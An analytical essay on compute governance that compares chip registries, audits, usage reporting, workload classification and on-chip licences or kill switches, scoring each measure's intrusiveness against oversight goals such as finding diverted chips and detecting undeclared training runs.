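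Ansari describes a proposal to limit communication outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second. For a model with 400 billion weights, one 16-bit number for each weight adds up to 800 gigabytes. Sending that much data would take more than 13 minutes if the pod's whole outside link ran at 1 gigabyte per second, but chips in a large training run normally exchange results about once a second.

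Low-communication training, which could defeat checks for compute structuring, would also get around this limit. INTELLECT-1, a model trained across distant sites, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, long enough for the 13-minute transfer. If such methods work for the most advanced models, the limit would stop few large training runs but still obstruct scientists who need big clusters for other work.

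### Readiness

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms an international treaty would most need are also the least mature. On-chip meters, cryptographic proof of training, flexHEG claims and off-switches would suit a treaty well, but all still require R&D. Nobody had built either the flexHEG or Petrie's embedded switch and tested it against physical attack.

The finding has important exceptions. Ansari also considers physical inspection central to a treaty and rates it as deployable now. Chip registries and power monitoring suit treaties well too, and both are rated deployable or near-term. A treaty could therefore start with less restrictive measures, though they wouldn't give the same assurance. The ratings come from one researcher's reading of published work, not from tests.

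New hardware would take years to have much effect. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to all leading chip designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years. If work had begun in mid-2025, the new hardware would displace the old between early 2029 and mid-2033.

Firmware is faster to implement, and in 2024 Petrie estimated that a basic licensing system could be ready within a year. But an attacker with physical access to a chip can sometimes make it accept forged firmware by disturbing its voltage as it checks the signature. Doing this reliably to thousands of chips would be much harder than to one.

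Verification also needs less physical protection than enforcement. To verify what a chip has done, inspectors only need a seal that shows whether someone opened the enclosure, because they can then investigate. A seal won't stop an owner who no longer cares about getting caught, so to enforce a rule against that owner, the chip would have to disable itself when attacked.

### Whether on-chip checks are milder

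People who favour on-chip checks argue that these checks could reveal less than the alternatives. A provider that classifies workloads learns what each scanned customer is doing, whereas a regulator using a flexHEG might learn only that a company's chips had complied with a rule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds that the chips' owner would always know what it was proving and could refuse an illegal demand. If the chips also enforced the rules, governments might be able to leave most AI compute largely untracked.

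The right to refuse may offer little protection in practice, because a government could punish refusal or treat it as an admission of guilt. Yes-or-no answers can also reveal a lot if the regulator asks enough questions. Suppose a company's training run used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The regulator could ask whether the total was above 10²⁵, and then keep halving the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. Seven answers would narrow the figure down to a range of about 4 per cent. That is much more precise than the notices developers send under the EU's AI Act, which can be off by 30 per cent. A rule meant to reveal only "compliant" or "not compliant" would therefore have to fix the questions in advance.

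The opposing argument is that a measure that reveals little can still be restrictive if it can stop people's work. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the rules for enforcing chips could "very cheaply exert great power" over how people use them. The rules could also change after the sale. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor might block its chip unless the owner installed a firmware update about every three months, and any update could contain a stricter rule. Individual licences would go further by letting a government single out one company. A customer suspended by one cloud provider can look for another, but switching won't help if every advanced chip has the same lock.

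A "baseline ruleset" would limit this power by letting chips without a licence still run in small clusters or do specific jobs that authorities had approved as safe. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. For the guarantee to be credible, the baseline would have to be very hard to change, so regulators might be unable to close loopholes they found later.

Each side is largely right about a different kind of chip. A chip that can only sign statements is a fairly mild measure, while one that needs permission to work is a severe one. But a firmware update might turn the first kind into the second. To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues suggest configuring the chips only for verification and giving nobody the power to force an update.

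### Kill switches and backdoors

In 2025, Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for stopping them from starting up without a proper licence. The Chip Security Act doesn't require a lock that prevents start-up.

That summer China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia. It demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for Chinese data centres to comply with US export controls, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Transformer reported that the American tracking bill seemed to have added to the regulator's concerns. Foreign buyers may find it hard to tell a location check from a lock, since both could come in firmware that only the manufacturer can sign.

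Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied the allegation in a statement, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes the statement as an attempt to reassure regulators and the public. Reber also argues against adding such features in future. He notes that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar use GPUs, calls a built-in kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control", and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

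The point about hospitals and radar is weaker against proposals that cover only specialised AI chips in data centres. Nvidia has also limited its own products before, restricting cryptocurrency mining on some of them in 2021. But its warning about a single point of failure is sound. A hacker couldn't stop anyone's chips with a stolen licensing key but might stop all of them by attacking the licensing service.

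Reber's main precedent is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while leaving investigators a way to listen. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and the chip would send a block of data with each call that let investigators find and use the right key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that a caller could forge this block. Only a 16-bit checksum protected it, so a computer could find a forgery that passed after trying about 65,000 random values on average. The call would still be encrypted, but investigators couldn't listen. Few people outside government bought Clipper devices, and the government eventually abandoned the plan.

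NVIDIA presents Clipper as a warning that adversaries can exploit a backdoor. Blaze's discovery supports a different warning, that users can evade the control, because it helped them escape surveillance and did not help outsiders listen in. An on-chip lock would face the same problem, since the people with the most reason to break it would own the hardware. But unlike Clipper's keys, which exposed what people said, a licensing key decrypts nothing, so Lu's constitutional objection to forced decryption wouldn't directly apply. Buyers of advanced AI chips also have few alternatives to NVIDIA, while Clipper's customers could easily buy something else.

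### Scores

The table gives scores from 0 (least intrusive) to 4 for two monitoring versions and three enforcing versions. The scores are judgements based on the assumptions that a single regulator receives the information, asks only operators of large clusters for claims or meter readings, and fixes its questions in advance. Another assumption is that nobody can force an update that would let a monitoring chip stop work.

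| Scale | Yes-or-no claims | Signed meter readings | Fixed connection limit | Licence with a baseline | Licence for all use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of information | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of people covered | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Who receives the data | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Power to stop work | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Reversibility | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| New security risk | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

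The two monitoring versions each total 7. Claims reveal less than meter readings, but they create a greater security risk because the guarantee processor has access to everything that enters or leaves the chip. The connection limit totals 9. It reveals no information but is the hardest to reverse. It would rank as less intrusive than the claims if the scales for the kind of information and its recipients each counted more than about 1.7 times as much as the other scales.

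A licence for all use has a total score of 18, higher than any version of the other four measures. Adding a baseline lowers the total to 13 without making the licence more intrusive on any scale, so a government that wants licensing has little reason to omit the baseline unless it also needs to stop small jobs. The yes-or-no claims are no more intrusive than either kind of licence on any scale, and less intrusive on at least one.

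Yes-or-no claims are also less intrusive than reading on-chip counters on large jobs, which scores 8 in total, unless the scale for who receives the data is given more than twice the weight of each other scale. If the claims went only to the cloud provider, as the counter readings do, they would be no more intrusive than the counters on any scale and less intrusive on at least one.

Licences would allow a faster response to violations than monitoring would, but any version that needs new hardware would cover few chips at first. Even if manufacturers began selling chips with that hardware tomorrow, a developer could keep training frontier models on its older chips for about three years.

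## The least restrictive adequate measure for each oversight goal

Chips that need a licence to run could stop almost any forbidden project, but most oversight goals don't involve stopping anything. The table compares versions of the five measures, chosen because they come closest to meeting at least one goal. Usage reporting and on-chip measures each appear twice because their versions serve different goals. Each scale runs from 0 (least intrusive) to 4.

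| Measure | Kind of information | People covered | Who receives data | Power to stop work | Reversibility | Security risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with audits | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Identity checks on large customers, provider keeps records | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Usage reporting: provider totals | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Usage reporting: developers' threshold notices | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
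| Workload classification: on-chip counters, large jobs | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| On-chip: yes-or-no claims | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| On-chip: licence with a baseline | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 |

A low total doesn't make a measure adequate, so each goal needs a threshold for effectiveness. The thresholds used here are assumptions. They follow the looser reading of the necessity test, under which a measure only has to work well enough.

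### Finding diverted chips

Suppose a government wants to discover most diversions of 1,000 or more chips within six months. That would be soon enough to refuse the distributor's next order, but probably too late to recover the chips.

Identity checks, usage totals and workload classification can't meet this goal, because none shows where a chip is. The least restrictive remaining candidate is a registry based on holders' own statements, with a total of 7, but a shell company would sign a false statement. That leaves a registry with audits (8), a registry with signal timing (10), and a licence that smugglers would eventually fail to renew (13).

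Audits could be adequate. Suppose an inspector visits every high-risk site once in each half of the year, on a random date. If a large shipment disappears, there is about a five in six chance that a visit will follow within six months, and a shell company with no chips can hardly pass an inspection. The audits would therefore find half of all large diversions if the registry covered at least 60 per cent of them (0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5). Nobody knows whether it would, partly because smugglers can buy untracked chips inside the United States.

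If there were 400 high-risk sites, the visits would take about 18 teams, each making 45 visits a year. BIS has few inspectors abroad today, but under the standard in *McCullen*, that shortage alone wouldn't rule out audits.

Host countries can refuse entry to American inspectors, which is a harder problem. Signal timing doesn't require anyone on site, so it would be the least intrusive adequate measure in countries that do. Newsroom America describes signal timing as the toughest of the bill's options. Rehman notes that a single mechanism satisfies the bill, so the Commerce Department could make audits the default for risky buyers and require signal timing only where audits are impossible.

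### Keeping barred customers from renting compute

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, its November rule should ensure that nobody can circumvent export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. No measure could literally meet that standard, because a single rental under a false name would violate it.

A more useful goal is to prevent barred companies from training large models on rented chips. Even with 8-bit arithmetic, a cluster at the rule's threshold would need more than six months for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A customer with ten times as many chips could finish in about three weeks. An adequate measure should therefore identify most such customers before they start training, or within two weeks of the start.

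Only identity checks connect the chips to the customer. A registry lists the chips' owners, a provider's total doesn't include customers' names, and a classifier identifies the job but not the company running it. A chip licence could specify a permitted user, but someone would still have to find out who was using the chip.

If each provider keeps the records, the checks total 6. Sending them to the government raises the total to 8, but lets officials notice a customer that spreads its orders among several providers. That matters a great deal if the goal is to stop a company from running a chatbot. It matters less for a large training run, which is harder to split, so leaving the records with providers is enough for this goal.

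The Megaspeed case is the best reason to doubt this answer, because an ordinary check on the tenant in Johor might not have revealed a link to Alibaba. Ansari points out that a barred company can also move to a provider in a country with looser rules. But no milder measure could replace the checks, and adding a registry or a classifier wouldn't reveal a hidden parent company. A government that found the checks inadequate would have to enforce them better or accept a lower threshold.

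### Knowing national capacity

Provider totals have the lowest score in the table, but they measure the chip-hours customers rented rather than the chip-hours available. If a provider's chips are idle for a third of the quarter, its total will be a third below its capacity. The totals also leave out companies that use their own chips, unless the rule treats those companies as providers.

A better report would state how many chips of each type an operator has in the country, and every large operator would have to file one. It would still describe only the operator's own business, so it would keep the score of 5. These counts should be adequate if the goal is an annual figure accurate to within 10 per cent. A registry could supply the same figure, but it would also collect an entry for every chip and a record of every sale.

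Heim and colleagues describe a similar EU rule that already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy performance, including installed power. An advanced GPU draws up to a kilowatt, so the rule reaches sites with fewer than 500 of them. Installed power doesn't show which chips a site contains, but adding a chip count to the existing form would be a small burden.

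The reporting threshold must be low enough to cover most of the country's chips. President Biden's 2023 executive order applied to clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, according to Ansari. That is about 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, so a national total based on such reports would miss every smaller cluster.

Some governments may not need compulsory reporting. Epoch AI's estimates of who owns and uses the world's AI compute are fairly rough, but they place no duty on anyone. If a government needs only a rough figure, even the mildest reporting rule fails the necessity test.

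### Knowing who trains the largest models

Erben and colleagues recommended using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. An adequate measure would let a regulator identify, before release, the developers of nearly all these models and roughly how much compute each model takes.

Identity checks show who could train such a model but not who is training one. Reports from cloud providers come closer, but they miss developers that own their data centres, and they score 9 in total. A notice from the developer covers training both in the cloud and in the developer's own data centres, and scores 8. Part of that score comes from the European Commission's practice of publishing a list of models, which may be useful for other reasons but which a regulator doesn't need to learn who is training. A confidential notice to one regulator would lower the score for who receives the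 data from 3 to 2, and the total to 7.

Voluntary disclosure would be even less restrictive. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers. This works only while developers agree, and it would take only a few refusals to miss a goal of covering nearly all the leading models.

Notices depend on developers reporting their compute accurately. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the UK all relied on compute figures from the companies themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them. Provider records can fill only part of this gap, because a developer's rentals also include experiments that don't count towards the notice. But the records can show the most compute a developer could have used with that provider. If a company has rented 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP from a provider in total, it can't have trained a model of 10²⁵ FLOP there.

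Heim and colleagues suggest that before supplying enough compute for a very large training run, a provider should ask for proof that the developer has notified the government. The provider would learn only that a notice existed, and the regulator would receive no extra data. If the regulator later had reason to doubt a notice, it could ask the provider for specific records, much as tax authorities audit selected returns. The developer's notice is therefore the least intrusive adequate measure, provided that companies face penalties for false notices and providers keep their records in case the regulator needs them.

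However, the notices identify the models that used the most compute, which may not be the most dangerous ones. Through distillation, a developer can use a large model to train a smaller one, which may have comparable abilities while staying below the threshold. A regulator worried about particular abilities would also need to test models, whoever trained them.

### Detecting undeclared training

A government should set a much higher standard for detecting secret training, because a single missed run could matter a great deal. It might, for example, aim to detect 90 per cent of undeclared runs above 10²⁶ FLOP before they finish.

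A secretive developer won't send a notice, and its run could easily go unnoticed in the normal growth of a national total. A registry shows only the most computation the chips could have performed. The remaining measures are workload classification and on-chip claims, but the hardware for on-chip claims doesn't exist yet.

In a cooperative cloud, reading the counters on large jobs is the least intrusive version likely to be accurate enough. Its burden score is 8, compared with 11 for reading them on every job. A provider could reduce the burden further by checking its own records first and reading the counters only on jobs that looked suspicious. If it flagged 95 per cent of hidden runs from the records and then identified 98.9 per cent of those from the counters, it would find about 94 runs in every 100, compared with about 99 if it read the counters on all large jobs. Both rates are above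 the threshold, so the two-stage version is preferable under the test. But these rates are optimistic for a developer that disguises its work, and a government would need trials on real clusters before relying on them.

Classification fails where the developer runs its own data centre and can forge the readings. If one in five large secret runs took place in such a data centre, even perfect detection in the cloud would find only 80 per cent of all large secret runs. Classification limited to large cloud jobs is therefore not adequate by itself.

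Inspections could cover the rest. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technical methods that aren't yet feasible. Ansari rates inspections as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. A 90-day run would have roughly an even chance of falling between random half-yearly visits. Inspectors would have to come about once a month or leave a sealed meter on the site's power supply. That would be a heavy burden, but only on the few companies with data centres large enough for a frontier run.

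The best argument against monitoring only large sites is that developers may not always need them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that frontier-scale training could take place on many small clusters that current and proposed rules would miss. He also concludes that chip registries, combined with whistleblower programmes, short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work, could make such training detectable again. Because his estimates extrapolate from much smaller experiments, they justify keeping the threshold for large jobs under review, but not yet reading the counters on every customer's work.

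### Stopping a forbidden run

Suppose a regulator has good evidence that a training run breaks the law. An adequate measure would stop the run within a few days without disrupting unrelated work.

A registry, a usage report or a classifier can supply evidence but can't stop a run. The cloud provider can stop it if the developer rents its chips. Heim and colleagues describe several steps short of closing the account. The provider could slow the run during an investigation, give it fewer chips, shut down that run alone, or fine the customer. The regulator should start with the mildest step that would prevent the run from finishing.

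A pause is often enough at first, and a developer that has saved its progress can resume later. At $2 per chip-hour, a three-day pause on 10,000 chips would waste about $1.4 million of rented computing, or one-thirtieth of the cost of a 90-day run. That is much less than the cost of losing the whole run, but it is still a serious loss for an innocent customer, so the provider should have to give reasons and the customer should be able to appeal.

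An on-chip licence would be slower as well as more intrusive. If each licence lasted 18 days, as Petrie's example for existing chips might require, a forbidden run could continue for up to 18 days after the regulator stopped renewing the licence, whereas a provider can act within minutes.

A government can stop a data centre inside its own country without on-chip shut-offs, although these seem more useful when the operator can't be trusted. A court can order the company to stop, and officials can enter the building or have its electricity cut off. Cutting the power would stop every job on the site, so it should be a last resort. But it would affect only one operator, after a specific finding, whereas a lock in every chip would affect many lawful owners from the day they bought their chips.

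The case for on-chip shut-offs is therefore limited to operators abroad whose governments won't act. No available measure is adequate for them, because the shut-off hardware is still at the research stage and the chips already in those countries don't have it. Even with a finished design, governments could object that one state could switch off another's computers. Requiring several governments to approve a shut-off would reduce that concern but let each of them delay or block it.

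### Alternatives outside the five measures

A necessity test has to cover every available way of reaching a goal, including some that require nothing new from chip owners or cloud customers, such as analysing customs records. Ansari describes research that used trade data to identify hidden supply chains and the countries that chips passed through, and rates such analysis as deployable now. The data can show that a country imports far more chips than its data centres could use, but not which server is missing. Trade analysis is therefore a good way to choose sites for audits, but it can't replace the audits.

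Refusing exports also requires no monitoring, but it takes a choice away from every buyer in the target country. Congress was close to doing this for China in early December 2026. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The older H200 would presumably still get case-by-case review.

A ban may keep the newest chips out of lawful Chinese data centres, but it doesn't help find smuggled ones, and it may make smuggling more profitable. Extending it to Malaysia or Singapore would leave smugglers fewer chips to divert, but it would also deny chips to many honest operators. If audits can find most large diversions, a ban on sales to those transit countries isn't necessary for that goal. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival country's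 own chip development.

Audits of developers would give a regulator better evidence about declared models than cloud records can. An auditor with access to a company's training logs could separate failed experiments from the final run, which a regulator can't do from a provider's bill. This access is much more intrusive, since the logs may reveal trade secrets, but it would affect perhaps 10 to 20 companies and none of the thousands of other cloud customers. An audit makes sense as the next step when a notice and the provider's records don't match. But auditors can't easily catch a company determined to deceive them. Ansari describes a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level includes short-notice inspections and monitoring for active deception, which its designers consider not yet feasible.

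Protecting whistleblowers is the least restrictive way to look for secret training, and it covers the privately run data centres where classification fails. It doesn't create a database of customers or affect the jobs they run. Rahman lists whistleblowing among the most effective responses to hidden training and notes that whistleblower programmes work better against longer operations.

Whistleblower protection alone is unlikely to be adequate when the goal is to detect 90 per cent of secret runs. If 200 people know about a forbidden project and each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in any given year, the chance that at least one of them reports it is about 63 per cent over a year, but only 22 per cent over 90 days. The real chances are unknown and probably vary a lot between countries. Still, whistleblower protection places almost no burden on honest customers, so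 a government should have it in place before it starts reading anyone's telemetry.

### Packages and joined records

Several of these answers already combine measures. Auditors need a registry to know which serial numbers to look for, and without audits the registry's entries are unverified claims. Seferis and Fist's method for detecting split training runs also depends on several measures at once.

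Packages can also provide a backup if one measure fails. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) groups more than 20 verification mechanisms into six "layers", each a set of similar mechanisms with one for every part of the verification task. Suppose two methods each detect 70 per cent of secret runs. If their failures are independent, together they detect 91 per cent (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). If the same disguise fools both, they still detect only 70 per cent. A power meter and a whistleblower are therefore a better pair than two classifiers that read the same counters.

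On each scale, a package of measures is at least as intrusive as its most intrusive part. Identity checks on large customers have a total score of 6, and counters on large jobs have a total of 8. Taking the higher score on each scale gives the pair a total of 10, even if the provider keeps both sets of records. If the government received both sets, the scores for who receives the data and for security risk would probably each rise by a point, bringing the total to 12.

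Even that may be too low, because combined records can reveal things that no single record does. An identity file might show that a start-up rents 10,000 chips. Someone who also had the usage record, the job label and the registry's address would know that the start-up has been training a large model since March, in which building, and roughly how large the model could be by June. A rival or a foreign spy would value the combined records far more than any one of them.

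*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes joining records in a similar way. Cloud providers would verify customers above a compute threshold and log their usage under their verified identities. Chips could also automatically send the overseers data about large jobs. This would make split orders easier to spot, but it would also create the file the start-up has most reason to fear.

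A milder design would keep the records separate and combine them only for a particular investigation. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators could receive general usage figures on request, while providers keep the details confidential unless enforcement or a court case requires them. To catch split orders, a provider could ask a central service whether a customer's parent company was already renting above a set amount elsewhere, and receive only a yes or no. The service would still need some data from every provider, so this would reduce the exposure but not eliminate it.

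Adding a measure can make the whole package less restrictive if it replaces a harsher one. For example, according to Morrison Foerster, the November rule replaces a licence with a report by the exporter for qualifying American-headquartered buyers in Malaysia and the other four higher-risk countries.

Location checks could do the same if they led officials to approve sales that would otherwise be refused. Under the June text of the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Secretary may recommend such relaxations, but there appears to be no public case of a refused export going ahead because the buyer accepted tracking. The defence bill also seems likely to combine the tracking rules with the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China. Until a relaxation happens, a government should count tracking as an extra burden on buyers.

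### Different weights and the stricter reading

The totals give all six scales equal weight, which many people would dispute. The next table shows the totals for two goals under three other weightings. "Privacy" triples the scores for the kind of information and who receives it, "freedom" triples the score for the power to stop work, and "security" triples the score for new security risk.

| Goal and measure | Equal weights | Privacy | Freedom | Security |
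|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Diverted chips** | | | | |
| Registry with audits | 8 | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| Registry with signal timing | 10 | 18 | 10 | 16 |
| Licence with a baseline | 13 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| **Undeclared training in the cloud** | | | | |
| Counters on large jobs | 8 | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| Counters on every job | 11 | 19 | 11 | 15 |
| Code inspection, large jobs | 14 | 26 | 14 | 22 |

Audits remain the least intrusive way to find diverted chips under all four sets of weights. Signal timing would rank ahead of them for someone who gave enough weight to what an inspector might see. The licence would rank ahead of audits only if both privacy scales counted more than six times as much as the rest.

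The answer is firmer for undeclared training in the cloud. Reading counters on large jobs is no more intrusive on any scale than reading them on every job or inspecting code, so no weighting of the scales can make it the more intrusive measure. The weighting could still affect whether a government thinks the search is worthwhile.

The stricter reading of necessity weakens the test far more, because an alternative must then work as well as the government's proposed measure. In the earlier invented example, audits led to the recovery of fewer smuggled chips than continuous location reports, so audits would not qualify as an alternative if the government proposed those reports. For undeclared training, the two-stage search would find 94 runs in 100, so it would not qualify if the government proposed reading the counters on every large job, which would find 99. Reading the counters could in turn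 fail to qualify if the government proposed code inspection and that caught the last run. On this reading, a government can justify almost any intrusion by proposing a measure that is slightly more effective.

For the other goals, identity checks with records kept by providers would also fail the stricter reading, because a government that held all the records could catch more split orders. Developers' notices would fail if a proposed alternative also caught developers who lied. The two measures most likely to pass are exact chip counts from large operators and suspension by a cloud provider. The chip counts should measure national capacity about as accurately as a registry, and suspension is faster than waiting for a chip's licence to run out.

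New hardware could change the answer for undeclared training even on the looser reading. If chips could produce reliable yes-or-no claims about the work they run, those claims would have a total score of 7, against 8 for the counters, and would stay ahead of the counters under all four sets of weights in the table. Ansari advises governments to fund research on such mechanisms and not to pass laws that assume they already exist.
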